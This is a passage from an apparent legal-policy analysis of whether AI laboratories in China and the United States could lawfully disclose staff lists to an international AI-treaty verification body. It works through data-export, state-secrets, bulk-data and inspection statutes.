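| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three routes |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information of more than 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
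| Sensitive personal information of more than 10,000 people | Security assessment |
| Personal information from an operator of critical information infrastructure | Security assessment, unless an exemption applies |
| Important data, in any quantity | Security assessment |

The number of people on the Beijing list is less than 1 per cent of the 100,000 threshold in the first row. If the laboratory updated the list every quarter and the CAC counted each version separately, the total would still be 3,200 entries a year. But the threshold applies to all the company's data exports. A laboratory that runs a popular chatbot and sends its Chinese users' details to servers in Singapore may pass 100,000 people by February, and could then need a contract or certification for the list as well.

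The list may also contain sensitive personal information, which Article 28 defines as information whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The article's examples include financial accounts, a person's whereabouts and "specific identity". Payslips with bank details clearly qualify, and building access logs probably do. Identity numbers are not among the examples, but the examples are not exhaustive, and identity numbers could qualify because of the harm a leak might do. A person's job might also qualify. In September 2024, TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published guidance that counts an occupation unsuitable for disclosure as a specific identity. This is more likely to cover security engineers at a frontier laboratory than canteen staff.

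If the list is sensitive, the laboratory could use a standard contract or certification, because 800 people is far below the 10,000 that trigger a security assessment. The verification body would dislike both options. China's standard contract applies Chinese law and makes the foreign recipient accept the CAC's supervision, which an international organisation with immunity would resist as firmly as it resists the European clauses. Certification, under rules in force since January 2026, also involves examining the recipient's safeguards, so an institution that answers to one member state would be judging the body that inspects that state.

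Article 39 also requires the laboratory to tell each engineer who the foreign recipient is, what it will do with the data and how she can exercise her rights against it. The laboratory must also obtain her *separate consent*, meaning explicit consent to this particular use. If the consent requirement applied in full, 60 refusals among the 800 would leave the inspector with the same problem as in Paris. The last paragraph of Article 13 appears to solve this by removing the need for consent wherever a statutory duty or another listed ground applies. The duty to inform remains, though other articles make exceptions for secrecy. Before the export, the laboratory must also assess the effect on its staff, and it must keep the assessment for at least three years.

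### Why the human-resources exemption does not fit

The 2024 provisions also waive the three routes when an employer really needs to send staff data abroad for "cross-border human resources management" and does so under lawful workplace rules and a collective contract. This exemption appears to cover the Beijing list, which consists entirely of staff data. Unlike the exemption for small exports, it also covers sensitive information.

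HSF Kramer's *PRC new data regulations eases cross border transfer of employee data* (2024) presents the rules on exporting employee data as help for employers. 黄 and 郭, in *在华外企向境外提供 HR 数据的合规问题*, link them to a government policy of supporting data flows between foreign-invested companies and their headquarters. They say that sending staff data to the parent group is the most common data export these companies make. Their list of reasons for sending it includes "compliance and disputes" as well as pay and training, so a laboratory could argue that answering an arms inspector is part of compliance. But they tell companies to work out which of these activities really belong to human resources management, and checking a state's declaration is not managing staff. They also warn that a company exempt from filing still has its other duties.

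Duan, Hu and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the provisions similarly in *春和景明，波澜不惊*. They expect much lighter burdens for companies that export data out of strong necessity or purely for internal management, and continued caution about sensitive information and important data. Sending data to an external inspectorate is clearly not internal management.

Article 35 of the State Council's *Network Data Security Management Regulations*, in force since January 2025, lists the grounds on which a company may send personal information abroad. They include a security assessment, certification, the standard contract and a real need to send the information to carry out a statutory duty. If a Chinese law ordered frontier laboratories to open their staff records to the verification body, the laboratories could therefore export the names on the last ground alone, whether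 or not the information was sensitive, provided that the list was not "important data". The same law would also remove the need for consent.

A laboratory's location may also make export easier. Article 6 of the 2024 provisions allows pilot free-trade zones to write a *negative list* of data that still need one of the three routes, and exempts companies in the zone from all three for data not on the list. Artificial intelligence was one of five industries on the first negative list for Beijing's zone, published in August 2024. A laboratory registered there would have to compare each field of its personnel list with the current negative list. It could lose the exemption later, because the zone can revise its list with the approval of the provincial cyberspace commission. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI, but the article affects personnel lists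 less than its subject suggests, because it concerns research support, ethics and the monitoring of risks.

### Whether the verification body is a foreign authority

The blocking provisions still apply to transfers that are exempt from the export routes. Article 41 of the PIPL and Article 36 of the DSL both forbid giving data stored in China to a "foreign judicial or law enforcement" authority without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Under both articles, those authorities handle foreign requests according to the relevant laws and treaties, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity.

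The two articles bind different parties, which English readers can easily miss. In China Justice Observer's translation of Article 41, "no organization or individual" may provide the data. The Chinese text beside it restricts only the personal information processor (个人信息处理者), in this case the laboratory, and Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information* translates it that way. The official Chinese text of the DSL article is wider and covers organisations and individuals in China (境内的组织、个人).

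The difference matters for interviews. An engineer who describes her own job to an inspector is not a personal information processor, so Article 41 does not stop her. Article 36 of the DSL does bind her, but it covers only data, which the DSL defines as a record of information. If she speaks only from memory, she arguably hands over no record, but she does if she brings the project's staffing plan.

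In ordinary usage, "foreign judicial or law enforcement authority" (外国司法或者执法机构) means the courts, prosecutors and agencies of another country, and the drafters evidently did not have an arms control inspectorate in mind. The verification body would belong to all its members, including China, and would check compliance with a treaty rather than enforce any country's domestic law. The PIPL's wording supports this reading, since its drafters mentioned international organisations in Article 12, which refers to cooperation with "other countries, regions, and international organizations", but not in Article 41.

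A laboratory still has reasons to be cautious. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include any executive branch of the American government, such as the Justice Department or the securities regulator. They also note that the DSL's first draft covered only law enforcement agencies and that the second added judicial ones. Both drafts applied only when the foreign agency had asked for the data. The final law dropped that condition, so the prohibition also covers volunteered data.

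An inspector on loan from a foreign ministry would make the problem worse, particularly if he reports home. So would a rule that sends evidence of a violation to member states for sanctions. Some American courts have declined to apply Article 36 to evidence requests, reasoning that the opposing party, not the court, makes them. Transnational Litigation Blog calls this reasoning weak because the evidence normally ends up before the court anyway. A Chinese regulator could similarly argue that Article 36 covers names given to an international body if that body then passes them to Washington.

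Based on the wording alone, neither provision appears to cover an independent verification body. A laboratory's lawyers would still be unwise to rely on this reading without written confirmation, because the laboratory and its managers would face the penalties if it were wrong.

If the provisions do apply, every disclosure needs approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* (2021) pointed out that the DSL doesn't explain what counts as a transfer to a foreign authority or how a company obtains permission. Court evidence at least has an established channel. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, a foreign court sends its request to the Ministry of Justice under a treaty, or to the foreign ministry if there is none, and a Chinese court carries out approved requests. An arms inspector who wants to compare a payroll with a declaration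 during a three-day visit can't wait for that process. The agreement would have to name a Chinese authority and either give approval in advance or require a decision within hours or days. The US and Chinese governments had to settle this kind of access for American audit inspectors in their 2022 audit agreement.

If the provisions don't apply, the ordinary export rules still do. China can also stop the transfer under Article 42 of the PIPL, which lets the CAC put a foreign organisation on a public list of restricted or prohibited recipients if its use of personal information infringes the rights of Chinese citizens or endangers national security. The article's wording does not exempt international organisations. A leak of 50 names from the Beijing list could give the CAC grounds to stop all further declarations.

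The blocking provisions depend on where the data are stored and who receives them, so inviting the inspector to Beijing does not avoid them. Showing the inspector a payroll on the laboratory's own screen could breach them, just as emailing it could.

Zhou and colleagues consider that Article 36 of the DSL does not cover data that a company generates in China but collects and stores directly in another country. The verification body might therefore be able to request staff records from the American parent of a Beijing subsidiary whose staff system has always run in California. If the subsidiary first stored the records in China and later sent them to the parent, Zhou and colleagues would still expect the subsidiary to need approval before the group shows them to a foreign authority. If the parent extracts the data itself, the subsidiary's liability may depend on whether it controlled the system,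 knew of the disclosure or agreed to it. This route would apply to a few foreign-owned laboratories but to none of the Chinese companies that matter most to a verifier.

### When the ministry holds the list

The ministry could send the names instead. Article 36 of the PIPL requires state bodies to store in China the personal information they handle, and to carry out a security assessment if they truly need to provide it abroad. This requirement has no minimum number of people, so a ministry would need an assessment to export even 8 names, while a private laboratory could export 800 ordinary records without one.

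Article 36 does not say who conducts this assessment, only that the relevant departments may have to support and assist. Article 40, which covers large companies and operators of critical infrastructure, assigns their assessments to the national cyberspace regulator (CAC). One reading of Article 36 is that the ministry can run its own assessment with help from the CAC and the security services. The assessment would then be quick if the ministry had political instructions to comply, but under different instructions it could go on for a year without the ministry refusing to provide the list.

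The ministry could not avoid the rule by delegating the task, because Article 37 extends it to organisations that the law authorises to manage public affairs. An AI safety institute with a legal mandate to collect declarations would therefore be bound too. Article 38 of the DSL also requires state bodies to keep the personal information and business secrets they learn confidential, and forbids them to pass these on illegally. The word "illegally" leaves room for a lawful transfer, but again some law has to provide for one.

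If the ministry sends the list, the blocking provisions are largely no longer an obstacle, because the state has approved the transfer. As in France, though, an inspector looking for people missing from the declaration could not rely on payroll copies that had passed through the ministry.

### A treaty whose conditions "may be followed"

Under Article 38 of the PIPL, if a treaty that China has joined sets conditions for providing personal information abroad, those conditions "may be followed" (可以按照其规定执行). The 2025 regulations repeat the clause almost word for word.

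Negotiators can write a Chinese export route for a personnel list into the agreement itself. A treaty could replace the standard contract with its own confidentiality rules and arbitration, and the verification body would not have to accept the CAC as its supervisor. The EDPB's safeguards for European transfers would provide much of the content for these treaty provisions.

The PIPL's treaty clause uses the word 可以 ("may"), which imposes no duty. China's Civil Procedure Law, by contrast, provides that a treaty applies where it differs from the statute, except where China has made a reservation. The PIPL's clause also does not specify who may choose to follow the treaty's conditions. If the laboratory may choose, it can use the treaty as a defence, but if the CAC may insist on the ordinary route, the treaty gives the laboratory no certainty.

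The clause also refers to treaties that set conditions for providing personal information. An agreement that only required each party to "declare relevant personnel" might not qualify, because it would set no terms for exporting the names. A memorandum of understanding may not qualify either, because the clause refers to treaties and agreements that China has concluded or joined.

It is also unclear how much of the law a treaty can override. The treaty clause is in the article on export routes, while the rules on separate consent, domestic storage and foreign authorities are in later articles. Article 41 also refers to treaties but still requires approval. Cautious drafters would therefore name each of these articles in the treaty and have China confirm that the statutory duty to report staff also covers sending the data abroad.

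The largest gap is that the treaty clause covers only personal information, not important data. Article 37 of the 2025 regulations requires a security assessment for exports of important data and contains no similar exception. The treaty could therefore allow names to be exported as personal information, but the list would still need a CAC assessment if it were classified as important data.

### Grading the list

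Article 21 of the DSL requires the state to grade data by the harm that a leak or misuse would cause. It creates a category of important data and a higher category of core data, which concern national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. Ministries and regions draw up catalogues of the important data in their fields.

The national standard GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect in October 2024, sets out the method for grading data. According to Linklaters' *China*, it absorbed rules on identifying important data that regulators had earlier planned to issue separately. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre for information on security trade controls, translates the relevant parts in its note on the standard and explains that "GB/T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory. The standard's central table grades data by who a leak would harm and how badly.

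| Who or what a leak would harm | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economy, social order or public interest | Core | Important | General |
| An organisation's or individual's rights | General | General | General |

If one engineer's row on the Beijing list leaked, she could receive unwanted job offers or, at worst, threats against her family. Because the harm falls on an individual, the row is general data, however grave the threat. KPMG (2024) shows how companies can divide general data into four levels, and even especially serious harm to a person only raises the record to the fourth. If a rival hired her, the laboratory's loss would fall on an organisation and lead to the same grade.

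If the project field across all 800 rows shows that 120 people train large models with Chinese chips, a foreign agency could infer how much effort China devotes to replacing American hardware and whose loss would hurt China most. The list is important data if this does even general harm to national security, and core data if the harm is serious. The classification depends mainly on which line of the table the harm falls under, and hardly at all on the number of people.

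A lawyer arguing for the lower grade could cite a note in the standard that data affecting only an organisation itself or individual citizens are generally not important. The lawyer could also cite Annex G, which lists the factors for identifying important data. Its item (f) covers data that concern China's scientific and technological strength, affect its international competitiveness or relate to export-controlled goods, but the examples, such as source code, circuit layouts, key parameters and test data, do not include lists of employees. Many of the 800 have also already published their names and employer.

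The case for the higher grade is stronger than this suggests. The examples in item (f) are not exhaustive, and the allocation of 800 specialists is good evidence of technological strength. Item (q) adds data that may affect security in many fields, including artificial intelligence. Item (h) comes closest to covering a list of names. It includes sensitive lists of government and defence customers that an attacker could use for social engineering (deceiving people to get into a system). A list of a laboratory's security engineers would be at least as useful to such an attacker. The definition of important data also refers to data about a specific group or of a certain precision and scale, so a collection can be important even when its individual entries are not.

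A list with the project field would probably count as important data, while one with only names, employers and dates could reasonably count as general data. That gives negotiators a reason to keep the two lists separate. The verification body could receive the shorter list through the ordinary routes and inspect project assignments in China under a special procedure. But the shorter list is less useful, because the body could not use it to connect anyone with a declared training run.

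Under the standard, data also become important when the authority in charge of the sector assesses them as such, so the laboratory's own view is not final. Companies must identify and report data that may be important, and the authorities then notify them or publish the classification. Until they do, under Article 2 of the 2024 provisions, a company need not apply for a security assessment of the data as important data. A government willing to let the list leave China could therefore leave it unclassified and, if it later changed its mind, impose the requirement by notifying the laboratory as late as the morning of an inspection.

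Once classified, the list needs a security assessment whatever its length, and neither the human-resources exemption nor the statutory-duty ground can replace it. Under rules from 2022, the CAC has 45 working days (nine weeks) to assess an application after accepting it, and may take longer in complicated cases. That delay might be tolerable for a first declaration but not for an urgent inspection. An approval lasts three years. The exporter may not exceed the purpose, scope and scale that the CAC assessed, so the first application should cover quarterly updates and a growing workforce.

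A company that disagrees with the result can ask the CAC for a reassessment, and the second result is final. Article 24 of the DSL also lets the state open a national security review of data activities that may affect national security, and decisions in those reviews are final too. The verification body therefore could not easily tell a genuine security concern from an attempt to hide 50 engineers. Unless the agreement fixes the grade of each field before the first declaration, China can lawfully withhold the list without giving inspectors a reason they can test.

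### State secrets and espionage

If an authority classifies the list as a state secret, the Law on Guarding State Secrets applies to it under the DSL and the 2025 regulations. CAC approval to export personal information would then not be enough.

China revised its state secrets law in February 2024, with effect from May. National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters that vitally affect national security and interests, that the authorities have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a given period. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the earlier definition, and the side-by-side Chinese texts in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) show the same wording in 2010 and 2024. The categories of state secrets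 include secret matters in science and technology. The March 2026 translation by JETRO, the Japanese trade agency, was still of the 2024 revision.

The definition gives the laboratory some protection, because an employee list becomes a state secret only through a formal decision, not merely by being sensitive. China Justice Observer reports that the revised law requires classification to be necessary and reasonable, and requires organisations to review their secrets every year. *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (China Justice Observer, 2024) explains that implementing rules in force since September 2024 require the responsible bodies to keep lists of secret matters. Article 5 of those rules (State Council, 2024) forbids classifying anything that the law requires to be public. Article 5 would seldom help, however, because a personnel list would be confidential under almost any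 agreement.

In criminal cases, the requirement for a formal classification decision protects people less than the definition of a state secret implies. China's Supreme People's Court stated in a 2001 interpretation that someone who illegally supplies unmarked material to a foreign recipient can be guilty of supplying state secrets if he knew or should have known that it concerned national security. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of Chinese oil wells, although he maintained that companies in the industry commonly traded such information. A manager in Beijing deciding whether to show an inspector an unmarked project list would have such cases in mind.

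The 2024 revision also introduced *work secrets*. These are matters that state bodies and other covered organisations produce or obtain in their work. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would do some harm. The ministry's correspondence about the list could easily qualify. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* acknowledges that the term is vague and worries foreign companies. It attributes the broad wording mainly to a drafting habit that leaves room for later rules, rather than to an attempt to give the government more power. Even if that is right, nobody could tell the verification body in advance which documents the term covers.

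The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023 with effect from July, also covers material that no authority has classified. Its definition of espionage includes illegally providing foreign organisations with state secrets or intelligence and, since the revision, with other documents, data and materials that relate to national security and interests. As with the DSL, much depends on the word "illegally". A laboratory that discloses records under a Chinese statute and with written approval should be safe, but an engineer who discloses them on her own risks prosecution.

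Chinese law deters whistleblowers, who are one of the main checks on a false list. Suppose a laboratory leaves 50 engineers off its declaration and one of them reports the omission to the verification body. She has told a foreign organisation, without approval, about people who work on a sensitive technology and whom the state may have wanted to hide. Article 5 of the secrecy law imposes a duty of secrecy on every citizen. The Counter-Espionage Law also allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might endanger national security, so the verification body could not count on interviewing her abroad. An agreement that relied on Chinese whistleblowers would need a Chinese law that makes such reports legal, and even then few people would want to be the first to rely on it.

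### What a wrong disclosure would cost

The administrative fines are moderate for a large company, apart from those in the PIPL. DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), gives a maximum fine of 1 million yuan for unlawfully exporting important data, but the official Chinese text has a higher tier of up to 10 million yuan for serious cases.

| Breach | Fine for the company | Fine for the people responsible |
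|---|---|---|
| Breaching the PIPL (Article 66) | Up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the breach; in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million yuan and a possible ban from senior posts |
| Giving data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement authority without approval (DSL, Article 48) | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if the consequences are serious |
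| Exporting important data unlawfully (DSL, Article 46) | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 to 10 million yuan in serious cases | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; 100,000 to 1 million yuan in serious cases |
| Endangering national security by breaching the rules on core data (DSL, Article 45) | 2 to 10 million yuan | Prosecution if the breach is a crime |

In serious cases the authorities can also suspend the laboratory's business or revoke its licence, which would hurt a frontier developer far more than a 5 million yuan fine. Zhou and colleagues note that the DSL doesn't define who is "directly responsible", and they think the term could cover the head of IT, the data protection officer, the chief lawyer or whichever executive made the final decision.

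Criminal law matters more to those individuals. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. Another article permits the death penalty for the most serious of these offences.

All these penalties are for disclosure, and no Chinese law punishes a laboratory for refusing to show its payroll to an international inspector. A compliance officer with any doubt about the list is therefore safer waiting for a written order from Beijing. A statute implementing the agreement would have to penalise refusal as well, and protect anyone who disclosed records in good faith under it.

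## United States law: privacy statutes and the bulk data rule

Suppose the agreement also covers a laboratory in San Francisco whose company declares 800 of its 2,000 employees. American law has no general requirement that an employer have a legal ground before disclosing staff records, and no general limit on sending them abroad. Unlike France, which would need a statute to permit the disclosure, the United States would need one mainly to compel a laboratory that refused.

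### Why there is no general privacy law

Congress has passed separate privacy statutes for sectors such as health care, banking, credit reports and children's websites. Two recent bills that would have created a general law failed. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the full House, and its successor stalled in 2024. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, especially California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue companies. Neither bill would have given the 800 much protection, because both excluded data that employers hold about their employees.

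The sector statutes affect only a few of the records behind the list. Disability law, for instance, requires employers to keep staff medical records confidential, and the credit reporting statute limits the use of background checks. An inspector who looks only at contracts and payroll would rarely need medical records or background checks.

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 prohibits data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China and three other countries. According to Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025), a broker under this act is a business that passes on data it did not collect directly from the people the data describes. The laboratory collected its employees' details directly from them, so the act should not apply to those details. The act might apply to contractors' details if a staffing agency supplied them, but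 only if the laboratory discloses them in return for something of value.

### What the bulk data rule covers

The nearest American equivalent to an export control on names is a Justice Department rule. Executive Order 14117 of February 2024 directed the Attorney General to keep certain countries from obtaining Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) implemented the order and took effect in April 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It was still in the government's online edition of the code in July 2026 (eCFR, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*). The rule is meant to prevent espionage and blackmail, and it gives no rights to the people in the records. The countries it restricts, called *countries of concern*, are China (including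 Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The rule restricts a disclosure only if three things are true:

- A country of concern, or a *covered person* connected with one, gains access to the data.
- The data are sensitive and exceed a threshold, or they are government-related.
- The access comes through data brokerage or through a vendor, employment or investment agreement.

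Reading names on a screen counts as access, as it probably does in Europe and China. But an ordinary inspection would not meet the last condition, because data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to them or making a similar commercial deal. In one of the department's examples, an American researcher shares genetic data with a co-author in a country of concern, and the rule does not apply because nobody pays. In another, the rule applies because a university in such a country gives a researcher a grant on condition that she share the data. A laboratory that opens its payroll free of charge resembles the first case. The verification body should therefore be careful about compensating laboratories for inspections.

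### Testing the list against the thresholds

A cautious lawyer might worry that an operating licence granted in return for cooperation counts as payment. The laboratory would then have to rely on the thresholds, which are based on the number of people or devices in all the data that one American company has given one recipient over the past 12 months.

| Kind of data | Threshold | 800 declared staff | All 2,000 employees |
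|---|---|---|---|
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people | Below | Below |
| Financial data, such as bank details on payslips | More than 10,000 people | Below | Below |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people | Below | Below |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans that open doors | More than 1,000 people | Below | Above |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices | Below, at one device each | Above, at one device each |
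| Human genomic data | More than 100 people | Above, but irrelevant to an inspection | Above, but irrelevant |

If a file combines several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Adding bank details to the names and Social Security numbers lowers the limit to 10,000 people, and adding face scans lowers it to 1,000. The 800 people are below both limits, but a fast-growing laboratory could exceed the lower one within a year if it declared 201 new people and showed their face scans too.

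The search for engineers left off the list is more likely to cause trouble under the rule, because the inspector has to look at all 2,000 employees. Face scans of that many people exceed the threshold, but the laboratory can leave them out, because the inspector only needs to know who entered the building and when. The entry log is harder to leave out because it contains that information. The rule treats any record that places a person or device within 1,000 metres as precise location data, and its definition of a device seems wide enough to include a badge with a chip. At a technology company with 12,000 American employees, the bank details on the payslips would also exceed a threshold. Pseudonymising or encrypting the records would not help, because the rule counts such data in the same way.

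The rule largely excludes the fields that a foreign intelligence service would want most. It does not cover names and birth dates linked only to other contact or demographic details, and its list of identifiers does not include employer, role or project. One of the department's examples complicates this reading by treating a list of home addresses as linked identifiers once the seller describes them as the addresses of serving officers. Even so, a personnel list of 800 rows would be far below the threshold of 100,000. A Social Security number matters more under the American rule than the project field, which is the strongest reason to classify the list as important data in China.

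The rule sets no threshold for *government-related data*, which includes location data from listed sensitive sites and any sensitive data that a party "markets" as belonging to current or recent federal employees or contractors. If the project field showed that 40 engineers worked on a Pentagon contract, and their rows also contained Social Security numbers, a lawyer might ask whether the laboratory had marketed the data as belonging to government contractors. Reporting data to an inspectorate is hardly marketing it, but the laboratory could avoid the question by omitting the Social Security numbers.

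### Whether a Chinese inspector is a covered person

Whether an inspector is a covered person depends mainly on where she lives and who employs her. If the verification body has its seat in Vienna, a Chinese citizen who lives there and works only for the body is not a covered person. She would be one if she were on loan from a Chinese ministry and still its employee, or if she lived mainly in China and travelled to inspections. The Department of Justice explains that a country of concern can compel people who are in its territory or work for its companies to share information. China's National Intelligence Law also applies to citizens abroad, so the inspector in Vienna may face more pressure than the rule accounts for.

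If the body's principal place of business were in China, the body and its foreign staff outside the United States would be covered persons. This could matter because in 2025 China proposed Shanghai as the seat of a World AI Cooperation Organization.

The rule treats anyone in the United States as a "U.S. person", so even an employee of a Chinese ministry is not a covered person while she inspects a laboratory's payroll in San Francisco. A separate provision forbids evasion, and the department's example is a data broker who invites a buyer from China to collect the data in the United States and take them home. An inspector has a legitimate reason to travel to San Francisco, because the laboratory is there, but taking a copy of the payroll back to Beijing would make her visit look more like the department's example.

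The Attorney General can also designate any person, anywhere, who is likely to act on behalf of a country of concern. The designation takes effect when the Justice Department announces it and remains in force while the person contests it. The US government could use this power against an inspector it distrusted, but the restrictions would not apply to an inspection that qualified for an exemption.

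### The exemptions for official business and international agreements

The rule exempts official business of the United States government, including both an agency's authorised activities and transactions under an agreement with the government. If the Commerce Department collected the list and sent it to Vienna, the rule would not block the transfer. The laboratory could also sign an agreement with the department, but the agreement would have to cover inspectors' access specifically. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a federal grant pays only for a research institute's equipment, and the exemption does not cover the institute's later data sharing with a foreign laboratory.

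A second exemption covers transactions that federal law requires or authorises, or that take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The rule lists 15 such agreements, including five with China on customs, criminal evidence, tax, science and health, and one with Macau on tax reporting. Others concern civil aviation, postal payments and the World Health Organization. None deals with arms control, but the list is not exhaustive, so an AI agreement that required named declarations should qualify. It would not need Senate approval as a treaty, since one of the 15 is a protocol between the US and Chinese health departments. A summit statement that bound neither side and authorised no exchange of data would be a much weaker basis for the exemption.

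The department says the exemption does not cover agreements, such as trade agreements, that merely ease commercial data flows, so an AI accord about open markets and the free movement of data would not help an inspector.

The drafters should also state which records inspectors may see. During consultation on the rule, a commenter asked the department to let drug regulators from countries of concern see identifiable patient records during inspections. The department was not convinced that this proposal adequately addressed the security risk, and kept its exemption for drug approvals limited to coded or de-identified data. It can license individual transactions or classes of them, but it can revoke a licence at any time, so licences are a poor basis for a permanent inspection regime.

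### Once a federal agency holds the names

The Privacy Act of 1974 would apply to the Commerce Department if the department collected the list, but it does not apply to the laboratory. The act governs how federal agencies obtain, use and disclose information about individuals, according to Stuessy's (2023) overview for Congress, *The Privacy Act of 1974*. It applies to records that an agency looks up by name or identifier. According to the Department of Justice, agencies must publicly announce each system of such records, and they need a person's written consent to disclose her record unless one of twelve exceptions applies.

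The most useful exception for a personnel list covers a *routine use*, meaning a disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish the use and allow 30 days for comment. The privacy group EPIC complains that agencies have exploited this exception to avoid the limits on sharing (EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974*). That criticism is fair for vague notices, but a notice that named the verification body would describe the purpose of collecting the list. The department could publish this notice before the first declaration and would then not need 800 signatures.

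Another exception allows disclosures that the Freedom of Information Act requires. Anyone, including a foreign company, can request records under that law. The agency could refuse on grounds of personal privacy or commercial secrecy, but a statute exempting the list would be safer.

The Privacy Act protects only American citizens and lawful permanent residents, as APDU's *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) explains. If 250 of the 800 were in San Francisco on temporary work visas, the act would not stop the agency from disclosing their rows. Under the bulk data rule, by contrast, all 800 are U.S. persons. French and Chinese engineers abroad would also have no rights under the Privacy Act if the verification body passed their names to an American agency, so European regulators have good reason to insist on a ban on onward transfer. APDU also notes that the act does not generally cover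 White House bodies that only advise the president, such as the National Security Council.

Citizens and permanent residents can ask to see and correct their records and can sue for damages. To win damages for a leak, an engineer would have to show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. The Supreme Court held in *FAA v Cooper* (2012) that the act compensates only financial loss. If a foreign agent used a leaked list to threaten her family but she lost no money, she would get no damages under the act.

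### What California gives employees

California's Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023. The laboratory must tell the 800 what it collects and why, let them see and correct their data, and delete some of it on request. They can also limit some uses of sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers and precise location, and opt out of the sale of their data. Opting out would not remove anyone from the personnel list, because giving names to an inspector without getting anything in return is not a sale.

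The act's limit on new purposes matters more. A company may use personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected them, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Inspection is a new purpose, as it is in Europe, so a laboratory that wanted to cooperate voluntarily should change its staff notice well in advance. Even then, a regulator might object. A federal order would largely remove this obstacle, since the act does not prevent companies from complying with federal law.

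Employees have few ways to enforce these rights themselves. They can sue under the act over some data breaches caused by poor security, but the state's Attorney General and privacy agency enforce most of its other provisions. The California constitution also protects privacy against private employers. An engineer could use it to challenge a voluntary disclosure, and a court would weigh her privacy interest against the laboratory's reasons for disclosing. Employees in most other states have less protection.

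### Compelling a laboratory to open its records

The United States already lets international inspectors into private companies under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, found in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. Inspectors may examine records and other things on the premises that bear on compliance, but the statute excludes "personnel data" and research data unless the convention requires access to them. If Congress copied this text to implement an AI agreement, the agreement would have to expressly require access to staff records, and probably to project records as well.

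The government must first ask the company for consent, which the company may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the company refuses a routine inspection, the government applies to a judge for an administrative warrant. Its sworn statement must show, among other things, that the convention is in force and covers the site, and that the inspectorate followed the agreed selection procedure. The statement must also identify the documents and areas the inspectors want to search. The judge must issue the warrant promptly, even without evidence that the company has done anything wrong. Wilfully blocking an authorised inspection is unlawful.

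If a company refuses a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another, the government needs a criminal search warrant. To get one, it must show probable cause and describe precisely what it wants to search. An anonymous tip that the company has hidden 50 engineers might not be enough. The AI agreement should therefore require inspectors to compare the personnel list with the full payroll in every routine inspection, so that the verification body can look for omissions before it has evidence of any.

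The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* allows an agreement for a particular facility to replace the standard procedure. Such an agreement could specify which payroll columns an inspector sees at the San Francisco laboratory. The chemical weapons statute also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis, and Congress might similarly require payroll copies to stay in the United States.

Another part of the statute protects confidential business information that the government obtains under the convention. It exempts this information from freedom of information requests and makes wrongful disclosure by officials a crime, but lets the government share it with the convention's inspectorate. A list of names alone might not count as business information, so an AI statute should mention personnel lists explicitly. The president can refuse a chemical inspection on national security grounds, much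 as the United States excludes security-related activities from nuclear safeguards.

### The three legal systems compared

The table assumes a binding agreement, with national laws to carry it out.

| | Europe (France) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Nobody case by case if the treaty contains adequate safeguards; otherwise the Commission or the CNIL may have to | The CAC if the list is important data; possibly other authorities under the blocking provisions | Normally nobody if the laboratory consents; a judge if it refuses |
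| On what ground | A statutory duty to report, plus a valid route for the transfer | A statutory duty to report, plus treaty terms or another export route | Consent, or a statute and a warrant; a published routine use if an agency sends the list |
| What the employee can do | See and correct her data, complain to a regulator and go to court; object to the ministry's use but not to the laboratory's report | See and correct her data, complain or sue; refuse only where the law requires consent | In California, see and correct the laboratory's data; if a citizen or permanent resident, do the same with most agency records and sue for some violations |

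## National-security exemptions and what they do and do not permit

A French minister could appeal to national security either to send the Paris list despite the GDPR or to keep it in France despite the agreement. Sending it would require an exemption from data protection duties, and keeping it would require a right to withhold information.

National-security exemptions don't oblige anyone to disclose a name. If the GDPR doesn't apply to a ministry, the ministry may be free to send the list, but the verification body gains no right to receive it. Only the agreement and the national laws that implement it can create that right.

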